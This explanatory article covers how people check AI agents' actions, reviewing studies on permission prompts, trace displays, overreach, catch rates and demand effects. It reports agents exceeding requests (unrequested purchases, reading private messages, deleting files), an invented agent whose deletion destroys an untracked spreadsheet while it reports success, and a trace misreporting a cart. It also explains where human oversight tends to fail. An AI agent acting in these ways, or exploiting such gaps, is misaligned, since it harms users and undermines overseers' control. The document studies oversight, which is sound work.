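# How people check AI agents' actions in controlled studies and in real use

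## What checking an agent's actions involves, and two ways to study it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a command line, files or a web browser. Each step it takes with a tool, such as running a command or submitting a form, is an action. Some actions are unwanted, such as deleting a file that somebody still needed or sending data to the wrong place. Companies that make agents therefore give users ways to approve, watch, stop and reverse what an agent does, and rely on users to catch the unwanted actions. Researchers study how well people do this by running experiments and by analyzing usage records from products on the market. Most of those records concern coding agents, which write and change software, and many come from the companies that sell the agents.

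### One task, from request to commit

An invented coding task shows when a person can check an agent's actions. A developer maintains the code that produces a shop's sales reports. There are two versions of the code, and she asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to merge them and clean up whatever remains. The folder with the older version also holds a spreadsheet of exchange rates that a colleague once corrected by hand. A project rule keeps spreadsheets out of git, the version control system that stores the code's history, so this is the only copy. The developer has forgotten about the spreadsheet. The agent reads the files, edits the code, deletes the old folder, runs the tests and reports success. She then commits the result, recording it in git as the new version.

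She can first check the agent's work when it presents its plan, before it changes anything. According to Anthropic, in Claude Code's plan mode the agent explores the project and writes a proposal without editing the source. The user can rewrite the proposal, send it back or approve it. Her agent's plan includes the line "remove the old reports folder". This accurately describes the step that will do the damage, but it looks harmless to anyone who doesn't remember the spreadsheet.

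She approves the plan and chooses Claude Code's Manual mode so that she can confirm the changes herself. New sessions now start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user. In Manual mode, the agent reads project files without asking but stops before most edits, shell commands and uses of the network. At each stop she sees a permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before it happens. After several prompts for edits, she gets one for `rm -r reports_old`, which deletes the folder. She can allow it once, allow it and turn off further prompts of that kind, or refuse.

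The deletion and the test run both trigger a prompt because both are shell commands. The prompt is easy to mistake for a warning, but she has to tell the two actions apart herself. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, uses the term "user-in-the-loop" for systems that ask the user to decide whether an action is acceptable instead of detecting violations automatically. It distinguishes these from systems that turn to the user once software has found a violation. Some settings skip the prompt. Claude Code has a mode that accepts edits automatically, and in that mode a deletion inside the project also runs without a prompt. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a preset for its coding agent, Codex, under which commands in the working directory also run automatically.

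While the agent works, the developer can also follow its trace, the displayed record of what it did and the reasons it gave, and interrupt it. This works best for errors that take time. If the agent starts rewriting the wrong module, it may need several minutes, so she can stop it halfway. But deleting a small folder takes a fraction of a second, so the folder is already gone by the time she sees the command in the trace.

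Once the agent has finished, she opens the diff, the list of lines added, removed or changed since the last commit. It shows the merged module and the removal of the old code files. Git never tracked the spreadsheet, so she could read every line of the diff carefully and still miss its loss. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) treat code and actions as two separate things to check because a command can delete data, or reading a file can expose a secret, without affecting the resulting code.

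The tests also pass, because none of them opens the spreadsheet. Passing tests are good evidence about the behaviour they cover, but no evidence about anything else in the folder.

The last possibility is to undo the agent's changes. Claude Code has a rewind function, but Anthropic warns that it restores only changes made with the agent's own file-editing tools, not those made by shell commands, and that it does not replace version control. Git can restore the old code but not the spreadsheet. OpenAI advises users to start from a clean git status, with no uncommitted changes, so that an agent's work is easier to isolate and revert. The developer could have followed that advice and still been unable to recover the spreadsheet, because git leaves excluded files out of its ordinary status list. Products differ in what they can undo. Cline, another coding agent, saves a snapshot of the project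 files after every command as well as every edit. In this case, the developer's best hope is a backup of the whole disk.

### Five things the word "oversight" runs together

Regulators and researchers call all of this human oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when a risk calls for it. They add that to intervene, people need enough understanding to recognise that something needs doing and enough control to do it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the view from earlier work that overseers are effective only if they have causal power, epistemic access (the means of knowing what is going on), self-control and fitting intentions.

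These definitions separate knowing from doing. Interpreting evidence about agents requires a finer division, because a single figure for "oversight" may refer to any of five things: whether a person was asked, looked, detected a problem, acted on it, or recovered from it.

Whether the developer is asked to approve the deletion depends on the product and its settings. She looks if she reads the command before pressing the key for yes. She detects the problem if she recognises this deletion as one she does not want. She acts if she refuses, interrupts, or tells the agent to move the spreadsheet first. She recovers if she gets the spreadsheet back after the agent deletes it.

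Any of these can occur without the others. People can click through a prompt without reading it, or look without being prompted by following the trace. The developer might also look carefully and detect nothing, because the prompt gives the folder's name but not its contents. She would need to list the files, not reread the prompt. Or she might half remember the spreadsheet, assume the agent has dealt with it, and approve the action anyway.

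She might even act without detecting anything. A developer who refuses every deletion on principle saves the spreadsheet without making any judgement about it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which language models play the overseer, measures this difference by recording a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer rejects an error and also names the criterion that the error violated. Studies of people that record only yes or no cannot show whether someone refused for a good reason or was just lucky.

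### Catch rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Suppose that the developer answers 200 permission prompts over a fortnight, and that somebody who knows the project well afterwards sorts all 200 actions into unwanted and acceptable ones. The counts might be these:

| | Refused | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted actions | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Acceptable actions | 19 | 171 | 190 |
| All actions | 25 | 175 | 200 |

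The catch rate, which many researchers call the hit rate, is the share of unwanted actions or faulty results that a person detects and stops or corrects. Here it is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions or results that the person rejects, here 19 out of 190, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all actions or results that are unwanted or faulty, here 10 out of 200, or 5%.

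A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because someone who refuses every action catches 100% of the unwanted ones but gets no work done. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person tells bad actions from good ones, from the criterion, which is how readily she rejects any action. The usual formula for sensitivity is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. For the rates in the table, d′ is about 1.5. A person who refused at random would score 0 however often she refused.

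The base rate affects how likely a refusal is to be justified. In the table, only 6 of the developer's 25 refusals were justified, about a quarter. If 100 of 200 actions were unwanted, and she still refused 60% of the unwanted actions and 10% of the others, she would make 60 justified refusals and 10 needless ones. Six in seven of her refusals would then be justified, although her skill and caution had not changed.

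The catch rate also depends on when it is measured. If the developer allows a bad edit at the prompt, then notices it in the diff and reverses it, the edit can correctly be counted as missed at the prompt or as caught over the whole task.

### Controlled studies and telemetry

To measure how well people check an agent's actions, researchers have to know which actions were unwanted. In a controlled study they know because they put the unwanted action there themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes one such study. The company hired professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers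 knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Because each session had one known danger, the catch rate at the prompt is the share of sessions in which the tester did not approve the command.

Getting that knowledge requires an artificial situation. The testers were not working on their own projects, so none of them risked losing a colleague's spreadsheet. The researchers also set how often danger occurred, how obvious it was, and when anyone could stop it.

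Telemetry, the usage records that a product collects automatically, comes from people doing their own work. Organisations can export such records from Claude Code, and Anthropic documents them field by field. The entry for the deletion would give the name of the tool, the decision "accept", and a code for the source of that decision, in this case a one-time yes from the user. Other codes indicate a standing permission, an automatic decision under the settings, a refusal, or a prompt that the user dismissed without answering. With tracing switched on, Claude Code also records how long it waited for the answer. The text of the command appears only if the organisation turns on more detailed logging. The entry doesn't show whether the developer read the prompt, or that the folder held something she would miss. OpenAI describes a similar record for Codex, which shows whether an action was approved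 or denied and whether the user or the configuration decided.

A log of this kind gives the bottom row of the table, 25 refusals and 175 approvals. A second developer who refused 25 harmless actions and approved all ten unwanted ones would have the same totals but a catch rate of zero.

Companies can still learn a lot from such records, because the records cover enormous numbers of real sessions and more than one way of supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions and counts interruptions as well as automatic approvals, because approving actions is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic also acknowledges that people may review an agent's work later, where the company cannot see them. In both of these examples, Anthropic sells the product and chose what to measure and publish.

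People in an experiment may refuse few planted dangers while a product's logs show its users stepping in often. The two groups may really behave differently. A developer with her own files at stake may check more closely than a paid tester, or less closely after months in which nothing went wrong. Or the two figures may measure different things. If one is a catch rate at the prompt and the other counts interruptions of any kind, both could be true of the same person. Any gap between the two kinds of evidence points to a difference in behaviour only where both figures refer to the same one of the five activities, at the same point in the task, with a comparable share of unwanted actions.

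## What people catch when a study asks them to check

In instructed checking, participants know that their task is to judge or supervise the agent. The instruction may be narrow, such as deciding whether one finished answer is correct, or loose, such as supervising an assistant through a day of errands. In the main agent studies of this kind, participants still let through between a third and three fifths of the faulty results or unwanted actions. Ordinary users, who have other things on their minds, might catch even less, but whether these studies support that conclusion depends on who the participants were, what they knew, how many of the outputs were faulty and what consequences they faced for missing one.

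### Three small studies of a web-using agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Several of the researchers had helped build it. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The researchers describe no penalty for missing an error or reward for finding one.

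The researchers in the first study gave the loosest instruction. They asked participants to complete three tasks but didn't ask them to look for errors. Participants watched a demonstration, then ran the tasks at the same time while thinking aloud. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again as often as they liked. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant into an online cart. Another was to save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to an alphabetical file. The third was to calculate how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of day tickets.

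Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical errors, the participant and agent together got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9, the recipe task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium task in 10 of 12. These figures don't measure how often participants caught errors, because a successful attempt may have contained no error, or one that the participant corrected.

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of the three reached the correct answer. In the one failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart when the cart held only two. The participant read the trace and believed it. Opening the cart would have revealed the error, but reading the trace more carefully would not have.

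In the second study, participants judged the agent's output without supervising its work. The researchers told them to imagine that they had given the agent a task and were now coming back to determine whether the output was correct. Participants could answer yes, no, or that they had insufficient information. Eight of the 12 had taken part in the first study. Each of the 12 judged nine outputs produced with OpenAI's GPT-4o, six of which were wrong.

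The study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. The flowchart showed its main actions in order. The citation display was a short written justification with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification display was a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by a list of the assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was available beside each summary.

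| Display | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time on a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

The gap between 39% and 65% rests on small numbers, 9 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display was also tested on different tasks, only two of which had wrong outputs, so a display could have scored higher just because its pair was easier to judge. For some tasks, the researchers decided during the study to accept "insufficient information" as a correct answer.

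Many participants who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable because it had gone to a sensible website and taken the steps they would have taken themselves. A flowchart shows those steps, but not whether the agent carried out each one properly. The developer who approved "remove the old reports folder" similarly judged that the step was sensible.

The third study compared the plain trace with a new display that linked the specification checklist to highlighted passages in the trace. Twelve new participants got much the same instruction as before. Each judged eight outputs from GPT-5, a leading model at the time, and half of the outputs were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes, but nobody had to stop. Participants could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves.

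Accuracy went from 73% with the plain trace to 77% with the new display, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong outputs with each display, but rejected two correct outputs with the plain trace and none with the new one. The whole gain therefore came from avoiding two false alarms. Twelve participants are too few to settle whether the new display improves accuracy, since the confidence interval for the effect runs from a moderate loss to a large gain.

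Participants who found an error found it faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, although the interval for this comparison is also consistent with no difference. Participants who accepted a wrong output were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 with the plain trace.

The checklist may explain some of that confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met appeared with a green tick. They suggest that the ticks could have reassured people. A checklist based on an independent check of the website might have a different effect, but the researchers didn't test one.

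### Meeting fewer bad actions is not the same as stopping more of them

In the judging studies, every participant faced a fixed number of wrong outputs. When people supervise an agent as it works, how they supervise can change how many bad actions it attempts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated this effect from how well people caught bad actions. It tested four oversight strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely they involved the user.

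The agent took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but participants' success at intervening once such an action was visible did not improve as much. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how many problematic actions people encountered than how well they corrected them.

Suppose an agent attempts 20 problematic actions under one strategy and its users stop 10. Under a second strategy, which adds planning, it attempts 8 and they stop 4. The catch rate is 50% both times, but only 4 problematic actions go through instead of 10. Planning improved safety because the agent attempted fewer problematic actions, while users were no better at catching them. Readers need both the catch rate and the number of actions that go through to see this.

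Chen and colleagues also found that having the controls was not enough for people to intervene. It mattered whether they could tell, while the agent was running, that a risky moment called for a judgement. Nothing in the deletion prompt in the shop example showed that a judgement was needed.

### Supervising an assistant for a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) showed all 113 participants the same 18 scripted actions. The participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. Each received a flat $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. The simulation touched no real accounts, so approving the wrong action had no consequences for the participant.

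Participants read on the consent screen that they should answer carefully and that there were no right or wrong answers. They then read that an assistant would sort out their inbox and calendar, get them to the airport and wrap up their trip plans. The next instruction was: "Your job is to make decisions as it acts, like supervising a new assistant." The instructions contained no warning that some actions would go beyond the request.

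Seven of the 18 did, a base rate of 39%. Yan calls these actions overreach. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The study compared three ways of deciding what the assistant could do.

| Condition | Participants | How decisions were made | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | Participants answered 18 permission prompts | 59.6% |
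| Automated reviewer | 44 | A model let 8 actions run and referred 10 to the participant | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, then answered 10.9 prompts on average | 39.6% |

Participants who had to approve each action also let through 94% of the actions the task required, so their false alarm rate was about 6%. With a catch rate of 60%, that gives a d′ of roughly 1.8, somewhat higher than the imaginary developer's 1.5. By this measure they could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well, and they missed so much partly because they seldom refused anything.

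The automated reviewer referred all seven cases of overreach to each participant, along with only three required actions. Participants knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fitted the request. They still approved the overreaching action in 142 of the 308 prompts about overreach.

Setting rules in advance blocked the least overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the prompt appeared, and they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this condition. The block rate was 20 percentage points lower than when participants approved each action, a difference that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference from the automated reviewer did not. Some participants joined in a later round of recruitment for this condition only. Among those Yan had randomly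 assigned from the start, the block rate was 25 points lower than with approving each action, but only 16 of them had set rules.

Some of these approvals may not have been oversights, because Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, even if the participant might have wanted it. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 allowed the assistant to phone the airport and confirm the flight, while only 7 allowed it to announce their trip publicly. People who approved the call may have read the prompt properly and liked the idea. Excluding the phone call raises the catch rate in this condition from 60% to 68%.

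But personal preference does not explain all the approvals. Before the simulated day began, participants said what an assistant should do in a series of similar situations. In the condition with rules, 56 prompts were for a kind of action that the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have changed their minds when they saw the particular case, or they may not have looked closely.

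### Are these figures an upper limit?

The argument for treating these results as an upper limit on what users catch at work is that the participants knew they were there to check, had little else to do, and still missed a great deal. Users at work have a job to finish and nobody reminding them to be careful, so by this argument they will catch no more than the participants did, and probably less. If the argument were sound, a small laboratory study would be enough for a company to judge how far it can rely on its users.

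The share of errors that study participants catch is an upper limit for real use only if participants pay more attention than users do, are at least as able to recognise an error, and face errors that are no harder to find than those in real use. If any of these conditions fails, users could catch more than the participants did.

There is good reason to think that users are often less attentive than study participants. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on earlier research, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that users pursue their own goal while they supervise, and that people who answer prompt after prompt stop attending to what they approve. Several participants in the test of the new display said that they would not go to such trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

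Still, telling people to check doesn't guarantee their full attention. The people who approved each of Yan's 18 actions spent 142 seconds on them in total, or about eight seconds per decision. A study of programmers also shows that the same person may check quite differently from one hour to the next.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks, but the introduction told participants that these covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%.

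After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of hidden defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly. Practice may account for some of the improvement. Even so, 28% was not the most these participants could manage, although they had known from the start that passing the checks proved little.

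Participants had usually made some effort to check for the defects they left in the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened with each of these 43 defects. The participant did nothing beyond running the required checks in only six cases. In 23, the participant made a generic check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In five, they tested for a plausible problem that was not the actual one. In another five, they misread evidence of the defect that was on the screen. In the remaining four, they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

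The generic checks lacked a specific idea of what could go wrong. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The supplied example ran without trouble. To expose the fault, a participant had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance was not zero. Someone who doesn't suspect a problem with refunds can spend a long time checking and find nothing. Participants were often confident in faulty solutions, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they left in.

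**Skill and knowledge.** If people miss defects largely because they don't know what to look for, the argument depends more on whether participants know as much as users than on how much attention they pay. For technical skill, that varies with the user. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. The average for a mostly intermediate group is therefore a poor guide to what an expert would catch in a program she has maintained for years.

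Participants also usually know less about the task than real users would, because they did not write the request and the data belong to nobody they know. While pricing aquarium tickets, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where the aquarium is, and so did not qualify for residents' prices. Only two participants noticed this assumption, though a real family would know whether it was true. In Yan's simulation, participants could not tell whether the old work timesheet still mattered, because none of them had ever filled it in.

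Owning the task does not always help people check an agent's work. The shop developer had every opportunity to know about the spreadsheet but had forgotten it. People also give agents the work they understand least. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. Such a user may know no more about the task than a participant who first saw it five minutes ago. Participants could even be better informed about agents, since the employees in the Magentic-UI studies probably knew more about them than most of the public.

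Researchers choose errors that will produce informative results, and such errors are seldom typical. For two of the Magentic-UI studies, the researchers preferred tasks whose answers no single screenshot could confirm. Dissanayake and colleagues designed their hidden defects so that the automatic checks would miss them. Participants still fixed between 8% of the defects on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest, so a different selection of tasks could have moved the average almost anywhere in that range.

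Users also encounter errors that anyone would notice, such as a program that does not start. A study that leaves these out will tend to report a lower catch rate than users achieve across all errors. On the other hand, a defect in a large codebase may be much harder to find than one in a single short function. Faulty outputs also made up between a third and two thirds of what participants saw in these studies, and people who see errors that often may start to expect them.

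Time and opportunity to check also matter. The people who judged Magentic-UI's finished outputs had one sitting, with a five-minute target in the last study, and could not question the agent or send it back to work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set controls beforehand, planned with the agent, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the work afterwards. Planning might let a developer prevent an error that they would miss in the finished code. Some errors also come to light when people act on the output, as the family with the wrong aquarium price will probably discover at the ticket desk.

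A narrower version of the argument avoids most of these objections. If the same people reviewed the same outputs for the same amount of time but weren't told to check, they should catch fewer errors, provided the instruction was what kept them attentive. The laboratory catch rate is therefore a reasonable ceiling for a user who, much like the participants, asks an agent about an unfamiliar subject, has little to lose from a wrong answer, and decides in a few minutes whether to accept it. It is a much weaker guide to the developer at the shop, who knows her own code, has several chances to notice a mistake, and could lose an irreplaceable file.

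## How instructions and frequent errors change what participants do

Participants in an agent study may look harder for errors than they would at home because the researchers told them to, or because they have seen several wrong answers in a row and expect another. Either would raise the share of errors they catch. Any user whose agent failed that often would also grow suspicious, but only participants receive the researchers' instructions. How far a rate measured in the laboratory holds elsewhere therefore depends on which influence produced it.

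### Cues about what the researcher wants

Demand characteristics are cues in a study from which participants can infer what the researcher expects to find. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, included campus rumours, the recruitment notice, the researcher's manner, the setting and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment will guess that the researcher expects the score to change. Orne thought most participants want the study to succeed and so behave as they think the hypothesis requires, largely without being aware of it.

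He had seen how much people would do once they had agreed to take part in an experiment. Acquaintances he asked to do five push-ups as a favour wanted to know why, while those who had first agreed to take part in an experiment asked where to do them. In a pilot study, participants received some 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. An experimenter took away their watches and promised to return eventually, but gave up after five and a half hours, before the participants did. Other participants carried on for hours even though they had to tear every finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. These were informal trials with three or four people in a group.

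Orne then ran a more careful experiment on sensory deprivation, in which people spend hours cut off from sights and sounds. His participants sat for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich, so they were not actually deprived. One group had a red panic button. The other had no button and knew they were a control group. The two groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, six of them significantly by a lenient standard, because people took the button as a cue for how they ought to react.

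In an agent study, the cues can influence participants' judgments in either direction. Asking participants to judge whether an output is correct suggests that some outputs are not. But a participant who works for the company that built the agent may guess that the researchers hope it will do well. Orne also warned that when a cue is too obvious, people sometimes try so hard to be honest that they bias the result in the opposite direction.

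Being observed can change what participants do even when they don't know what the researchers hope to find. A tester may read a permission prompt carefully because someone is watching her screen. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, separate this effect from demand effects, while de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, note that psychologists count it among the demand characteristics. Separating the two suits studies of checking better, because researchers can hide a hypothesis from people who still know that someone is watching.

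Priming makes people think about risk beforehand, through a question or a warning. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an assistant might share with outside tools, and told them that the tools might be malicious or compromised, or might collect too much data. The warning was reasonable in a study of what people prefer once they know the risks, but it makes the answers a poor guide to what an unwarned user would allow. Priming can affect people even when they aren't trying to please anybody. The shop developer, for example, might have remembered the spreadsheet if she had just filled in a questionnaire about lost files.

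Frequent errors also change what participants do, but for a different reason. After several bad outputs, it makes sense to check more closely, even for a participant who hasn't been primed, isn't being watched, and doesn't care what the researchers hope to find.

### What a clue is worth when faults are rare

Suppose an odd phrase appears in half of an agent's faulty reports and a tenth of its sound ones. If two thirds of 3,000 reports are faulty, the phrase appears in 1,000 faulty reports and 100 sound ones, so a report with the phrase has a 91% chance of being faulty. If only one report in a thousand is faulty, then among 100,000 reports the phrase appears in 50 faulty ones and 9,990 sound ones, so a report with the phrase has about a 0.5% chance of being faulty.

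The general rule is that the clue multiplies the odds of a fault by five, whatever they were before.

| Base rate of faults | Odds before the clue | Odds after the clue | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 39% | 7 to 11 | 35 to 11 | 76% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| One in a thousand | 1 to 999 | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |

In one of the Magentic-UI studies, two thirds of the outputs were wrong. In Yan's simulated day, 39% of the actions overreached. The comparable share was 5% in the invented example of the developer and her 200 prompts.

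If following up the clue takes five minutes, a person facing the first base rate spends five and a half minutes for each fault she finds. At a base rate of one in a thousand, she spends almost 17 hours. A user who ignores the clue at that lower rate may be making a sensible choice, though the same behavior would look careless in a study.

Signal detection theory gives the size of the shift for a person of fixed skill. To keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, she should refuse an action when the evidence favours "unwanted" over "acceptable" by more than

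(1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless refusal)/(cost of a miss),

where p is the base rate. Take the developer's sensitivity, a d′ of 1.5, and treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. On the theory's usual assumption of two normal curves of equal width, she should catch 89% of the unwanted actions when two thirds of all actions are unwanted, at the price of a 39% false alarm rate. When 5% are unwanted, she should catch only 11%, with false alarms well below 1%. She can tell good actions from bad equally well in both cases.

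Misses usually do more harm than false alarms. If a miss is 19 times as harmful and 5% of actions are unwanted, the best policy is to catch 77% of the unwanted actions and accept a 23% false alarm rate. Even a perfectly rational checker's catch rate therefore varies with the situation, so a researcher can't measure it once and apply it everywhere.

People who check agents in real use also have to find out how often agents make mistakes. Yan's participants seldom refused anything even though the agents often overreached, perhaps because they got no feedback during the session on how often they had been wrong. Psychologists have used pictures for two decades to study whether people adjust to rare faults after longer experience.

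### Searching for things that are hardly ever there

In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other objects and report whether it is present. In a 2005 laboratory study modelled on baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often the target appeared. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

People miss rare targets for at least two reasons. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises the usual finding that both hits and false alarms fall when targets are rare, which suggests that searchers demand more evidence before reporting one. They also give up sooner on images where they have found nothing. Only the demand for more evidence matches the calculation above. Giving up sooner makes people worse at telling images with a target from images without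 one, because they leave some of the evidence unexamined.

Much rarer targets are hard to study in a laboratory because participants would need to search for weeks. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by analysing millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game on their phones. Of the 78 illegal items in the game, 30 appeared in fewer than 0.15% of searches. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of searches.

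That gap may exaggerate the effect of rarity, because the rare and common items were different objects and players had less practice recognising the rare ones. The laboratory comparison is better controlled but covers a narrower range. There is also evidence that some misses are slips of the finger. Searchers who respond too fast often realise it at once and can correct the mistake if the experimenter lets them change their last answer, but a user who approves an instant deletion at a permission prompt cannot take the approval back.

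Checking a shell command differs from looking for a knife in a suitcase because the whole command is in plain view. The two habits could still carry over from baggage screening. Someone who has approved several hundred harmless commands may want stronger grounds for refusing one, and may stop reading earlier. If so, studies in which a third or more of the outputs are faulty will overstate how often people catch the errors of an agent that seldom fails.

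### How hard do participants try to please?

Orne's examples suggest that participants will do almost anything for a researcher. Later experimenters tested this by telling participants outright what they hoped to find.

Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. One tested whether participants preferred news from outlets friendly to their own party by having them choose between items from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Some participants read nothing about the study's purpose. Others read that the researchers expected people to favour the friendly outlet, and in a later version some read the opposite prediction. If participants try to help the researchers, their preference for the friendly outlet should be stronger when they know the researchers expect it.

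It did not, and neither did the effects in the other experiments. Mummolo and Peterson next offered some participants 25 cents for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on support for military force. The bonus made no difference in samples from a commercial survey company.

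One reason may be that many participants did not absorb what they read. Afterwards, 33% of participants who had not been told the hypothesis picked it correctly from a list of six or seven, about twice the rate expected from guessing. In the first two surveys, explicitly stating the hypothesis raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) infers that demand effects may be absent from such surveys only because participants are not paying attention.

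De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth show how to set limits on how much the wish to please the researcher changes what participants do. Let *a* be what participants would do on average without that wish. The researchers encourage one group to do more and another to do less, and record the averages *a*⁺ and *a*⁻. If the encouragement is at least as strong as any hint already in the study, and people on average go along with it, *a* must lie between *a*⁻ and *a*⁺.

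The experiments tested weak and strong pushes to do more or less on eleven standard tasks, with about 19,000 participants. The weak push stated an expectation, for instance that people shown these instructions would work more, or less, than they normally would. The strong push was a request to do more, or less, that began "You will do us a favor if you." The groups pushed to do more and to do less differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations with the weak push and 0.6 with the strong one. In the most responsive task, the strong push produced a difference of more than 1 standard deviation.

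For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, such as whether someone refuses a planted action, one standard deviation is about 50 percentage points. A gap of 0.13 standard deviations would then be six or seven points, and a gap of 0.6 would be 30. This only converts the units and doesn't estimate an effect on checking, because none of the eleven tasks involved checking anything.

The closest to it was a test of plain effort in which people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes. When their pay did not depend on their score, the weak push barely changed how much they pressed, while the strong one changed it a lot. De Quidt and colleagues had people do the same task twice, first without any push and then with the strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change, and 5% did the opposite.

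Other recent work is consistent with the weak-push result. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tried to manipulate four classic results with strong cues, but could not remove or reverse any of them among laboratory, Prolific or Mechanical Turk participants. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* covers 2,254 people who received explicit cues. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

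The reassurance from the survey experiments mostly concerns differences between groups. If an urge to please adds ten points to the catch rate with both a plain trace and a new display, the difference between the two rates is unaffected, but each rate is still ten points too high. The survey experiments therefore offer some reassurance about studies that test which display works better, but much less about studies that estimate what share of dangers users will stop.

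The second difficulty is attention. Survey participants who skim the instructions cannot act on a hypothesis they never noticed, which helps protect a survey about news outlets. But attention is a large part of what researchers want to measure in a study of checking, and the participants who read closely enough to find a planted error are also the most likely to notice a hint that errors matter. In the working-paper version of *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) reported some evidence that more attentive people responded more when the researchers pushed them toward a particular response.

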